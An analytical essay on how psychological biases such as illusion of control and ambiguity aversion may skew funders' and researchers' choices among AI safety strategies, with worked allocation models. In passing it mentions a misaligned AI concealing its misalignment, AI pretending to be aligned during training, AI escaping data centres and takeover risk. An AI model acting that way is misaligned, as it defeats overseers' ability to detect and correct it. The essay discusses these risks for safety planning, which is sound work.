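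In the third experiment, 185 students also described how they felt about the task. Those betting on their answers accepted 71.9% of bets, compared with 45.6% for those facing apparently random bets. They were much more likely to say they could improve their performance within a week. But they felt slightly less competent than the other group, so feeling more competent cannot explain why they bet more.

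Goodie and Young suggest that people accept poor bets on skill because practice may lead to better bets later. This habit may be useful in ordinary life, but it made little sense in the experiment, since students saw the correct answer whether or not they bet. Goodie and Young also warn that people might take excessive risks when the immediate result matters, as in treating a patient, even if they know they are incompetent.

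The evidence does not clearly favor either account. Goodie and Young point out that fewer than a quarter of the students Heath and Tversky screened felt strong in one subject and weak in the other, so those who took part may have been unusual. But Heath and Tversky also questioned 100 volunteers at the 1988 Republican convention who had not been selected for uneven knowledge. These volunteers were still more willing to bet on their predictions for states they knew well than on equally confident predictions for other states. Goodie and Young did not test anyone truly ignorant, since even their weakest group got about 70% of the answers right.

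Both accounts also allow for ambiguity aversion. Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010), in *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, asked 47 students to imagine choosing between a lottery with a 70% chance of winning and a quiz on popular culture. A computer would pick either an easy quiz, which 90% of students could pass, or a hard one, which 50% could pass. Although earlier students had rated their knowledge of popular culture above average, 70% of participants chose the lottery. People may therefore avoid betting on a task they are good at if something outside their control makes the odds unclear. An alignment researcher might bet on solving a technical problem but not on whether a company would use the solution.

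### Judging options separately

Fox and Tversky argue in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995) that people avoid unclear odds when a comparison with a clearer option or a better-informed person makes them feel ignorant.

In one of their experiments, 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a ticket that could win $100 on the draw of a poker chip from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 chips in an unknown mix. Students who priced both tickets offered an average of $24.34 for the known bag and $14.85 for the unknown one. This ambiguity aversion disappeared when separate groups each priced only one ticket, with averages of $17.94 for the known bag and $18.42 for the unknown one.

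Later experiments have not always found this. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, found that judging the bets separately reduced ambiguity aversion but did not remove it. Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, gave 97 students similar bets with a $55 prize. One group offered an average of $15.33 for the known bag, and another offered $5.42 for the unknown bag. In a second pair of groups, the averages were $13.65 and $6.40. Each class received a single version of the questions, so differences between classes may have contributed, but gaps this large are hard to explain if ambiguity aversion requires a direct comparison. Comparing options probably strengthens the aversion, but people can feel it without making a comparison.

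Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people dislike betting on questions they know little about mainly when they think the answer can be known. In an experiment they cite, people bet on which of two apples had more seeds. They would pay more for the bet if nobody had cut the apples open yet than if somebody else had already counted the seeds. A machine-learning researcher might therefore be more reluctant to bet on a treaty if diplomats seem to know how the talks will go than if everybody admits to guessing, even at the same odds.

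### Researchers and legislators

Suppose a machine-learning researcher and a legislator each consider a technical project and a bill that they believe are equally good bets. If the competence effect carries over to this choice, the researcher will prefer the technical project and the legislator will prefer the bill. The control account predicts neither preference, because research and lawmaking both depend on skill. It predicts only that both people would prefer either option to an equally good bet that depended on luck.

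Choosing one's own field is usually sensible, because specialists can achieve more there. Good reasons are easier to separate from bias when people fund projects that others will carry out. Heath and Tversky's football fans had no influence over the games but still preferred to bet on them, and a donor with a technical background might likewise favour alignment grants. The donor might also overrate those grants, as the students overrated their predictions in their strong subjects.

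Heath and Tversky suggest that the competence effect might also explain why some investors put all their money into a few companies, presumably ones they know, even though spreading it would be safer. A donor could similarly put all their money into the few areas of safety research they know.

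## How each strategy looks to the people choosing

People who choose among AI safety strategies rarely face a choice as simple as the urns and quizzes used in laboratory studies. They can start on some strategies immediately, while others need two rival governments to agree. They find out quickly whether some efforts worked and may never find out about others. The tendencies that psychologists have measured vary with these differences, so we can extrapolate from laboratory results to predict which strategies each tendency would lead people to prefer.

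### Technical alignment

A researcher with access to a suitable model can start an alignment experiment without persuading a government or a rival company, and often has a result within days. But the result applies only to that experiment. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo argued that the most dangerous failures might stay hidden until it was too late to fix them, because a capable AI that knew it was misaligned could hide it. He also expects several changes in how companies build AI before superintelligence arrives, and any of them might force researchers to redo earlier work.

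Many conditions must also hold before a good result changes how AI turns out. Google's plan of April 2025 was to tighten safety measures as AI became more capable and to use AI systems for much of the alignment research. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* calls it the best plan from any frontier company, but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. The second column of this table is a rough judgement about who can influence each condition, and does not come from the article.

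| Condition in Google's plan | Who can influence it most |
|---|---|
| AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without large jumps | Companies, to a limited extent |
| Once dangerous abilities appear, there is enough time to find countermeasures | Companies and governments that can slow development |
| Google or someone else can tell what level of ability is dangerous | Researchers |
| Tests bring out a model's dangerous abilities if it has any | Researchers |
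| Google can align the AI that does the alignment research, or easily spot its misalignment, or use it safely without aligning it | Researchers |
| Google spends enough computing power on alignment instead of on something more profitable | Google's leaders |
| An AI useful enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten humanity's survival | Probably nobody |
| An AI short of superintelligence is able to solve alignment | Nobody |

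If the plan's eight conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 16.8% of the time. If a researcher's better tests raised one condition's chance to 90%, the plan's chance of success would rise to 18.9%, a gain of about two points. A researcher who mistook the ten-point gain they saw in that condition for the plan's gain would overestimate their influence almost fivefold.

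The 17% is probably too gloomy, because the conditions depend on each other. If AI improves at a predictable pace, for example, there is more likely to be time for countermeasures. The plan also contains some alternatives. Google could align its AI researchers, or catch their misalignment, or supervise them so well that their misalignment did not matter. The article's author wants many more alternatives of this kind, in "breadth-first" plans whose parts depend on different conditions. Three independent actions with a 30% chance each would give a 66% chance that at least one worked. (The author wrote the article soon after Google's plan came out but took a year to finish it, so the plan may have changed.)

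Most of the biases favour technical alignment among people who already do it. Their frequent successes could make them overestimate their influence, they can make many of the decisions themselves, and they feel knowledgeable about the subject. Unclear odds could count for or against it, depending on whether a researcher thinks about the next experiment, where the odds are fairly clear, or about all eight conditions, where nobody can state the odds with confidence.

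People who enter AI may also value control more than most. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, suspects that some very bright children grow up with too few peers and come to prefer ambitious projects, such as AI research, that they can do alone without anyone's permission. Benson-Tilsen calls the idea speculative and gives no data for it. It also concerns people who build AI, who may differ from those who try to make it safe.

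### Pauses

The head of an AI company can slow it down directly. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic put off training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic also waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later ones. A company that stopped for much longer than these short delays would fall behind, and Carlsmith points out that its rivals would go on creating the risks it had stopped to avoid. It could still put its resources into safety research and share the results.

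An international pause needs at least the US and China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which both governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains how the agreement could work between countries that do not trust each other. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments could track every new one. They would also use customer records and the high power consumption of large data centres to locate about 98.5% of existing chips, then move those chips to sites that both sides could inspect. The countries would then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities, and stop for several years once AI matched the most brilliant humans. Those AIs would do most of the alignment research, inside data centres built to stop them escaping.

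Alexander suggests that China might agree because its leaders share some of the same fears and because an enforced tie would suit a country that is behind. The proposers' 5–20% estimate of the plan's chances is a judgement, and Kokotajlo has already changed his, according to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with him. Such unclear odds may not put many people off, because in the experiments unclear odds deterred people less when a gain was unlikely.

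An agreement also has to last. Alexander notes that the main nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia held for decades before collapsing, but the 2015 deal with Iran lasted barely two years. China or the US might also hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them to build a dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take more than a decade, but better chips and algorithms would meanwhile make AI easier to build in secret. Alexander therefore thinks the two countries should aim to finish within a decade or two. A pause needs alignment research to succeed while it lasts, and Google's plan needs time that a pause could provide, so a donor who treats the two as rivals may undervalue both.

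Some critics want tighter restrictions. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that controlling data centres would not be enough if researchers kept publishing more efficient algorithms, because someone might eventually build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to limit what researchers could publish. Someone pointed out in reply that Plan A already includes attempts to slow progress on algorithms, and warned that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

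Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favour a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and then use it. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* argues that this strategy depends on fewer conditions than the three other scenarios Barnett and Scher consider, and that it has several ways of succeeding. It acknowledges that fewer conditions do not guarantee better odds. A plan with a single condition that has a 10% chance of being met is less likely to succeed than one with eight independent conditions that each have an 80% chance. But people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still support building an off switch without deciding whether to use it. Carlsmith makes a similar case for "building the brakes" in case stronger evidence of danger appears.

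Campaigners for a pause may work for years without learning whether they made any difference. But some of the work towards a pause is engineering, which gives feedback about as quickly as alignment research does. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo urged people who understand hardware to build devices that would let each country check how the other was using its chips. The devices might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. If the laboratory findings carry over, technical people who support a pause would prefer this work to lobbying governments, although the devices would achieve little unless governments agreed to install them.

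### When distrust defeats a pause

A country's beliefs about its rival can determine whether a pause happens. The table below shows the risks in Carlsmith's two-country example, assuming for simplicity that a country that races expects to build superintelligence first.

| Risk of extinction, as your country sees it | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 10% | 60% |
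| Your country races | 50% | 50% |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival races. Racing carries a 50% risk whatever the rival does, while holding back carries a risk of

10% × (1 − *q*) + 60% × *q* = 10% + 50% × *q*

Holding back is therefore safer as long as *q* is below 80%. The threshold is this high because holding back when the rival races adds only 10 points to the risk, while racing when the rival would have held back adds 40.

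Suppose both governments see the situation this way, and each thinks there is an 85% chance that the other will race. Holding back seems to carry a 52.5% risk, so both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right. If the technology were just as dangerous but each government put the chance at 75%, holding back would seem to carry a 47.5% risk, so both would hold back, and the actual risk would be 10%.

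Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, so each wants to join if the others will. People more often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Which comparison fits depends partly on how much a country minds losing. Suppose a government values a future that it leads at 1, a future that its rival leads at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Racing is then worth 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.675 if the rival also holds back but only 0.2 if the rival races, so the government should hold back only if *q*, the probability that the rival races, is below 37%.

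If the government instead thinks a future led by its rival is as bad as extinction, and values a shared future at 0.5, holding back is worth at most 0.45. It will then race even if it is certain the rival won't, so reassurance alone cannot produce a pause. The governments would need an enforceable agreement.

In a stag hunt, perceived control partly creates actual control, because governments that expect cooperation can make it happen. Researchers' confidence, by contrast, does not make an AI easier to align. In the first version of the example, a campaign that lowered both governments' estimates from 85% to 75% would prevent the race, but one that lowered them from 99% to 89% would change neither government's behavior. Campaigners could therefore be right to feel powerless for years, then fail to notice when they gained influence. Real governments contain many officials with different views,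 so their behavior would probably change more gradually.

Even an achievable pause might do harm. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports significant effort to restrain AI development, but badly designed restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian states an advantage or provoke a political backlash. Carlsmith also disagrees with advocates who want the field to drop technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint, since serious alignment work is worth doing even if the problem turns out to be hard.

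### Human enhancement

Biologists and their funders can start work on human enhancement without waiting for AI companies. But this work will reduce the risk from AI only if it produces a safe method, people use it, and somebody delays superintelligence in the meantime.

The case for it starts with tsvibt's argument that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, or how to persuade almost everyone not to build one for a century. People usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but a first failure with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. To succeed, people would therefore have to work out the theory in advance, which takes unusual intelligence.

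tsvibt also applies a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if people were already at the best possible level. More intelligence would therefore probably help. Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not a proof. Even if it is right, it establishes only the direction of the effect, and a donor also needs to know its size and how soon it would come.

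The obvious objection is that some of the cleverer people would build dangerous AI. tsvibt accepts this but expects other effects to outweigh it. Cleverer researchers might see the danger sooner. If nearly all the people who were plainly more able than today's AI developers called the work too dangerous, the developers would find it harder to continue. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to take the risk of building AI. These are plausible guesses, but no evidence can settle them yet because the people they describe do not exist.

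Kokotajlo is more sceptical of human enhancement. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, he suggested that enhanced children might race to superintelligence themselves, and go faster because they were cleverer. He also suggested that early brain implants might make some users slightly insane. A commenter replied that most enhanced people would want to stop anyone who raced, and that a population with much lower IQs would probably never have noticed the danger.

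The two turned out to be discussing different things. Kokotajlo had in mind a small group of exceptional children, while the commenter meant raising everyone's IQ by three standard deviations, or about 45 points. Kokotajlo thought enhancement on that scale was very unlikely within 60 years, even if a worldwide ban held AI back for a century. The commenter thought enhancement was the main thing to do with the extra time a long pause would bring.

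Even for a small group, the timing is difficult. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate its own research by the end of 2028, as Rodriguez and Cox report. Under Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040, when an enhanced child born in 2028 would be 12. Methods that work on adults could help sooner, but methods that change embryos need a much longer pause than Plan A provides. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a pause that long, and that with such a pause, enhancement would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Enhancement would then add only 0.4 points overall, and less after allowing for the chance that the science fails.

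For most people, the biases would make enhancement less appealing. Feedback takes decades, few people in AI safety know much biology, and a donor has little influence over whether the necessary pause happens. A biologist may see it differently, because laboratory work brings regular successes and uses knowledge the biologist already has. Unclear odds may count against enhancement less than its critics expect, because its chance of success is so low.

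### Governance

Legislators and regulators can act on governance directly, and everyone else has to persuade them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines principles for a US law on frontier AI. Stanton gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
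- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block both their release and their training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the wait at 60 to 90 days.
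- The law would also limit how fast AI's abilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But a government that blocked training would in effect be imposing a pause. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both national rules and international agreements, though less so about national rules, because governments already have the means to enforce them.

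Amodei argues, more explicitly than most, that the risk of an AI disaster depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. He rejects the picture people sometimes have of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. It is harder to know how much influence a single company has. Amodei believes that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. Amodei reports that after hearing this from a few people, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

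This is weak evidence of influence, because nobody saw what the rivals would have done otherwise. Similarly, people who pressed the button on every trial of the light-bulb task never saw whether the bulb would have lit without them. Amodei also acknowledges that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads the industry, leading speeds up the whole field. He recognises limits to that influence too. In a passage that Stanton quotes, he warns that one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public, so nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution.

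The proposals have critics on several sides. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out small ones. VandeHei and Allen report the argument that the costs are fixed, so a large company can absorb them but firms that make small custom models cannot. They add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

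Other critics fear that Anthropic will settle for too little. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim thought Anthropic's bill could even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model and might prevent stronger laws later. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

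Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied with this explanation, because a company that circulates a bill tells legislators what it would accept. The November outline calls for a power to block dangerous models but is not yet a bill.

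Feedback on governance comes faster than feedback on a treaty, but it is hard to interpret. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the experts Stanton interviewed disagreed about what would follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now cooperate. Many officials in Berger and Bosetti's study disliked options on which experts disagree, and officials like them might avoid a federal bill for that reason.

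State officials have more immediate control. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI transparency. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad.

The biases that favour alignment among researchers should favour governance among legislators. Legislators know how to pass laws, they take part in the decision, and a new law is a visible success. But a law affects the outcome only if officials enforce it, companies comply and the required tests find real dangers. A legislator who assumes that a vote has reduced risk makes the same mistake as a researcher who assumes that a successful experiment has. A company head who wanted to keep control would prefer a voluntary measure, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, to a longer wait enforced by a regulator. Amodei's request for a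 government power to block training is at least one case against that prediction, although a company may also accept rules it expects to shape.

### Choosing the plan within reach

A preference for what a person can influence may rest on a sound argument. Greenblatt ranks plans for reducing the risk of an AI takeover by how much political will they need. (Plan A in this list is different from the AI Futures Project's, although both need international cooperation.)

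| Plan | What is available | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | Ten years of safety research and slow, controlled progress |
| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years | Intensive safety work during that time |
| C | The leading company has a lead of two to nine months | Use the lead for alignment, then quickly hand work over to AI systems |
| D | A small team within a company has limited computing power | Get useful research from AI systems and prepare a reasonably safe handover |
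| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Build political will |

Greenblatt's advice to work mainly on Plans C and D is based on both the risk of a takeover under each plan and the probability that the world will be in a position to follow it. Helping with a much safer plan achieves little if that plan almost certainly won't happen and one's effort can't change this. The advice can look at first like a preference for control over better odds if one considers only the estimated risk of a takeover, which is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

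To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose there is a 40% chance that the world will follow Plan D, and that a year of work would reduce the takeover risk in that case by 0.2 percentage points. The year of work would then reduce the overall risk by 0.08 points. Now suppose that a year of campaigning would shift 0.1 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A. With Greenblatt's estimates, this would reduce the overall risk by 68% of 0.1, or 0.068 points, which is slightly less than the work on Plan D. If the campaign could shift 0.15 points of probability instead, it would reduce the risk by 0.102 points, which is more than the work on Plan D.

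The recommendation therefore depends on how easily people can create political will, which may have changed since Greenblatt wrote in October 2025. The leaders of several AI companies have since called for limits on AI, and AI became an issue in the US midterm elections. Such events should prompt someone who prefers Plans C and D for their leverage to reconsider, but not someone who prefers them because company insiders can act on them directly. Greenblatt's advice for Plan E also suggests that control is not the motive, because building political will depends on persuading other people.

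Plans C and D are options mainly for staff and leaders at AI companies, whose role Greenblatt stresses. An outside donor can't direct a company's safety team, just as they can't write a treaty.

### How the predictions change with the chooser

Each bias tends to favour the strategy closest to a person's own work, so people with different jobs should make different mistakes. Some of these predictions are better supported than others. The evidence is fairly good that some people pay for control and that people overestimate their influence when they have little. It is uncertain how unclear odds affect choices about unlikely gains, and Goodie's control account, a rival explanation to the competence effect, predicts no special preference for one's own field. In the table, "towards" and "away from" describe how a bias would shift a choice, compared with the one that the best available estimates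 of marginal effect support.

| Chooser | Misjudging one's influence | Wanting control | Reacting to unclear odds | Feeling knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Towards alignment | Towards alignment | Towards alignment, if the next experiment is the focus | Towards alignment |
| Pause campaigner | Towards a pause | Towards their own campaign, but less so within a coalition | Little effect, or towards a pause as a long shot | Towards a pause |
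| Biologist | Towards enhancement | Towards enhancement | Little effect, or towards enhancement as a long shot | Towards enhancement |
| Legislator | Towards governance | Towards governance | Away from strategies on which experts disagree | Towards governance |
| Head of an AI company | Away from pausing alone, towards trying to influence rivals | Towards voluntary measures | Away from relying on other companies or countries | Towards alignment and company policy |
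| Donor with a technical background | Towards projects with frequent visible results | Towards choosing grants personally | Towards long shots if they focus on a small chance of success, away from unclear odds if they focus on an unlikely catastrophe | Towards alignment |

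## How far a bias would shift a portfolio

A funder may know that a bias favours technical work without knowing whether it would move 3% of a budget or 40%. A simple model can relate the size of a bias to the size of the resulting mistake. All of the model's inputs are invented, so it can illustrate how the mistake depends on them but can't be used to estimate how much the field is losing.

### Dividing a budget of 100

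Suppose a funder divides 100 units of money between technical work (T) and a campaign for a pause (R, for restraint). Spending *x* units on either one adds this many percentage points to the chance of a good outcome:

*c* × (1 − *e*<sup>−*x*/50</sup>)

Here *c* is the most the strategy could add, 8 points for T and 12 for R. Returns diminish, so the first unit spent on T adds about 0.16 points and the 51st only about 0.06.

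If another unit would add more to one strategy than to the other, the funder should move money towards it. At the best split, the last unit therefore adds the same amount to both. To represent a bias, multiply the apparent value of T by *w*, where *w* = 1 means no bias. The funder then stops moving money when

*w* × 8 × *e*<sup>−*x*<sub>T</sub>/50</sup> = 12 × *e*<sup>−(100 − *x*<sub>T</sub>)/50</sup>

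Taking logarithms and solving for the amount spent on T gives

*x*<sub>T</sub> = 50 + 25 ln(*w* × 8/12)

An unbiased funder spends 39.9 units on T and 60.1 on R, which adds 12.79 points in total. The pause campaign has the higher ceiling, but putting everything into it would add only 10.38 points, because the last units spent would add little.

### What each bias costs

In the experiment where students bet on their own quiz answers or a partner's, the control premium ranged up to 15%, and a premium of 15% makes *w* 1.15. A funder who believes technical work is twice as effective as it is has a *w* of 2.

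Ambiguity aversion needs a different calculation. Suppose the funder knows only that the ceiling is between 6 and 10 points for T and between 2 and 22 for R. The midpoints are still 8 and 12. A funder who follows the maxmin rule judges each option by its worst case and so plans as if the ceilings were 6 and 2. The formula becomes 50 + 25 ln(6/2).

| Funder | Units to T | Units to R | Points added | Points lost |
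|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 39.9 | 60.1 | 12.79 | 0 |
| 15% control premium | 43.4 | 56.6 | 12.77 | 0.02 |
| Believes T is twice as effective as it is | 57.2 | 42.8 | 12.35 | 0.44 |
| Maxmin rule | 77.5 | 22.5 | 10.65 | 2.14 |

The maxmin funder loses 2.14 points only if the midpoints are the right standard, and an ambiguity-averse person may reject that standard. The maxmin split gives up those points to protect against the worst case. If both ceilings turn out to be as low as possible, it adds 5.45 points, compared with 4.70 for the unbiased funder's split.

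Overrating the pause does as much harm as overrating technical work. A campaigner who thinks R is twice as effective as it is would give T only 22.5 units and also lose 0.44 points.

With 8 billion lives at stake, even the smallest loss in the table amounts to about 1.4 million expected deaths. But that loss is only a seventh of one percent of what the budget achieves, and a funder could easily lose more by misjudging the ceilings. Splitting the money evenly, without estimating anything, would lose 0.15 points.

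### Budgets and all-or-nothing choices

Small biases reduce the total very little here because the last unit adds about 0.072 points in either strategy at the best split, so moving a little money between them changes almost nothing. A funder with a 15% premium stops shifting money to T when another unit would add 0.067 points there and 0.077 in R, so even the last unit moved loses only about 0.01 points. The loss grows roughly with the square of the bias, and a 30% premium would lose 0.06 points, about three and a half times as much as a 15% one.

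This protection depends on how quickly returns diminish. Replacing 50 with 200 in the gain formula makes returns diminish much more slowly, and the best split then gives T only 9.5 units. A 15% premium raises that to 23.4, a shift four times as large as before, and wastes 0.8% of the total gain.

Someone choosing a job usually can't divide their time so finely. Suppose a career in technical work would add 1.0 points and a career campaigning for a pause would add 1.1, though both figures are far larger than any real person's effect. With a 15% premium, the technical career seems to add 1.15 points, so the person chooses it and adds 9% less than they could have. If the campaigning career would add 1.2 points, the same bias would do no harm, because the person would still choose to campaign.

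In all-or-nothing choices, a bias therefore harms only the few people whose decisions it changes. If the pause's advantage over the technical career were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, a 15% premium would change 15% of decisions. The average loss across all decisions would be about 1% of the technical career's gain.

Small donors can divide their money, but their choice is usually closer to all-or-nothing. If the field already spends 50 units on each strategy, another unit adds 0.059 points if it goes to T and 0.088 if it goes to R, so a donor with one unit should give all of it to R. A control premium of 15% would not change that decision, but a donor who overrated T by more than half would choose T and lose about 0.03 points. Mistakes by small donors matter most when the field's money is already badly divided.

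Many donors split their gifts anyway. In the 2022 working-paper version of *On the Desire to Make a Difference*, Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor with $1,000 who thinks that each of two charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Dividing the money could lower the chance of achieving nothing to 25%. But if one charity is better in expectation, dividing the money also lowers the expected good. Greaves and colleagues argue that risk aversion justifies the split only if it concerns the donor's own contribution, not how well the world goes.

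A bias can also take away most of a small strategy's funding without reducing the portfolio's total value much. If human enhancement is added to the model with a ceiling of 4 points, the best split gives it 3.5 units, but a 15% premium on technical work cuts that to 1.1. Enhancement loses about two thirds of its funding, yet the whole portfolio loses only about 0.02 points. Enhancement's supporters could therefore be right that the field is biased against them and still overestimate how much correcting the bias would help.

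### From laboratory premiums to budgets

Treating a 15% premium as a *w* of 1.15 assumes that the premium applies to every unit of a budget. The quiz experiment cannot show whether it does, because the students chose between whole bets. A researcher might want control of one project but not care about controlling the rest of the field's money. In that case, *w* would be 1 for the units that determine the split, and the researcher would choose the same split as an unbiased funder.

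The effect of stakes on the bias is also unclear. The amount Korting's participants would pay for control rose almost in proportion to the money at stake. But according to Filippin and Crosetto, Dunn and Wilson found in 1990 that larger imaginary prizes weakened the illusion of control.

Experiments in which people divide money are a closer match. In *Illusion of control as a source of poor diversification*, Fellner-Röhling (2004) asked participants to reach a target profit by dividing money between two risky lotteries and a safe option. One way to reach the target was to invest equally in the two lotteries. Participants instead put too much into the lottery whose outcome they decided by rolling a die themselves.

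The bias vanished as participants gained experience. In the version published in 2009, it was also stronger when people could select for themselves and weaker when they started from a well-diversified default portfolio. The working paper reports that showing people earlier random outcomes reduced the biased investments, but the published article reports no effect on diversification. In both versions, people who had seen more good outcomes from a lottery were more likely to predict another and invested more in that lottery. A funder who has watched several technical projects succeed might do the same, although past success is better evidence of future success for a research team than for a die.

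Charness and Gneezy's results conflict with Fellner-Röhling's. Their participants decided how much of their money to invest in a gamble, and picked three of the six numbers on a die as winners. Most wanted to roll the die themselves if it was free, but Filippin and Crosetto report that people who wanted control invested no more than people who didn't. A preference for control may therefore affect who makes a decision without affecting how people allocate their money. The conflict might also be due to a difference in design, since Fellner-Röhling's participants could move money from a lottery they didn't control to one they did, while Charness and Gneezy's could only invest it in the gamble or keep it.

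People may also care who designed a portfolio. In *Illusion of Expertise in Portfolio Decisions* (2001), 72 people invested in four risky assets. The experimenters had set up the assets so that every combination had the same expected return and variance. Each group of four elected an "expert" based on an earlier task. Still, 64% of participants preferred their own portfolio to the group's average or the expert's. This preference didn't reduce their expected returns, but a donor who refuses to copy a better-informed fund may lose a great deal.

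Ryan, Baum and Evers (2024), in *Biases in Improvement Decisions*, found another way people can misjudge a budget. In 11 studies with 5,342 adults, people behaved as if they judged an improvement by the proportion of bad outcomes it removed. Raising a chance of success from 80% to 90% halves the chance of failure, while raising it from 10% to 20% removes only a ninth of it. People therefore value the first improvement much more, although both add 10 percentage points. The bias grew when decisions had larger consequences, and it led even experienced professionals to make worse choices.

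This could favour technical work if a funder compares a research step that will probably succeed with a political campaign that probably won't. Someone who valued improvements strictly by the proportion of failures removed would consider the first improvement in this example 4.5 times as good as the second. If *w* in the model were also 4.5, T would receive 77.5 units, the same as under the maxmin rule. Ryan and colleagues' finding does not imply a distortion that large for AI safety. The distortion should also disappear if the funder expresses both strategies as changes in the same overall chance of a good outcome, because a percentage point then removes the same proportion of bad outcomes whichever strategy adds it.

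Pessimists might still give too little to AI safety as a whole. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% may see little reason to pay for a reduction of one percentage point, because it removes only a ninetieth of the danger. The same reduction removes a tenth of the danger for someone who puts the chance at 10%.

### Strategies that affect each other

The model adds the two strategies' gains. If either strategy could prevent the catastrophe alone, and they succeeded independently, this would count some successes twice. Correcting for that would move only about one unit from T to R, because the chance that both succeed is so small. Other connections between strategies matter more.

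Safeguards can share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent and any one safeguard is enough, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be better than all ten.

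Dung and Mai then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the cheaper techniques train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on supervision from a weaker system. All three are vulnerable to these conditions:

- AI's abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The AI learns early in its development to pretend that it is aligned.
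- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises from it in dangerous ways.

Two other techniques complement each other better. In one, AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and in the other, researchers alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and nobody yet knows whether the two techniques work well together.

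A technique that fails often can therefore add more protection than a reliable one. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If we add a second that fails 8% of the time, but only when the first does, both will fail 8% of the time. If the second instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, both will fail 3% of the time. A researcher who backs only the methods they know best could easily choose the safeguard with the 8% failure rate, and the model would not show this mistake because it counts all technical work as one strategy.

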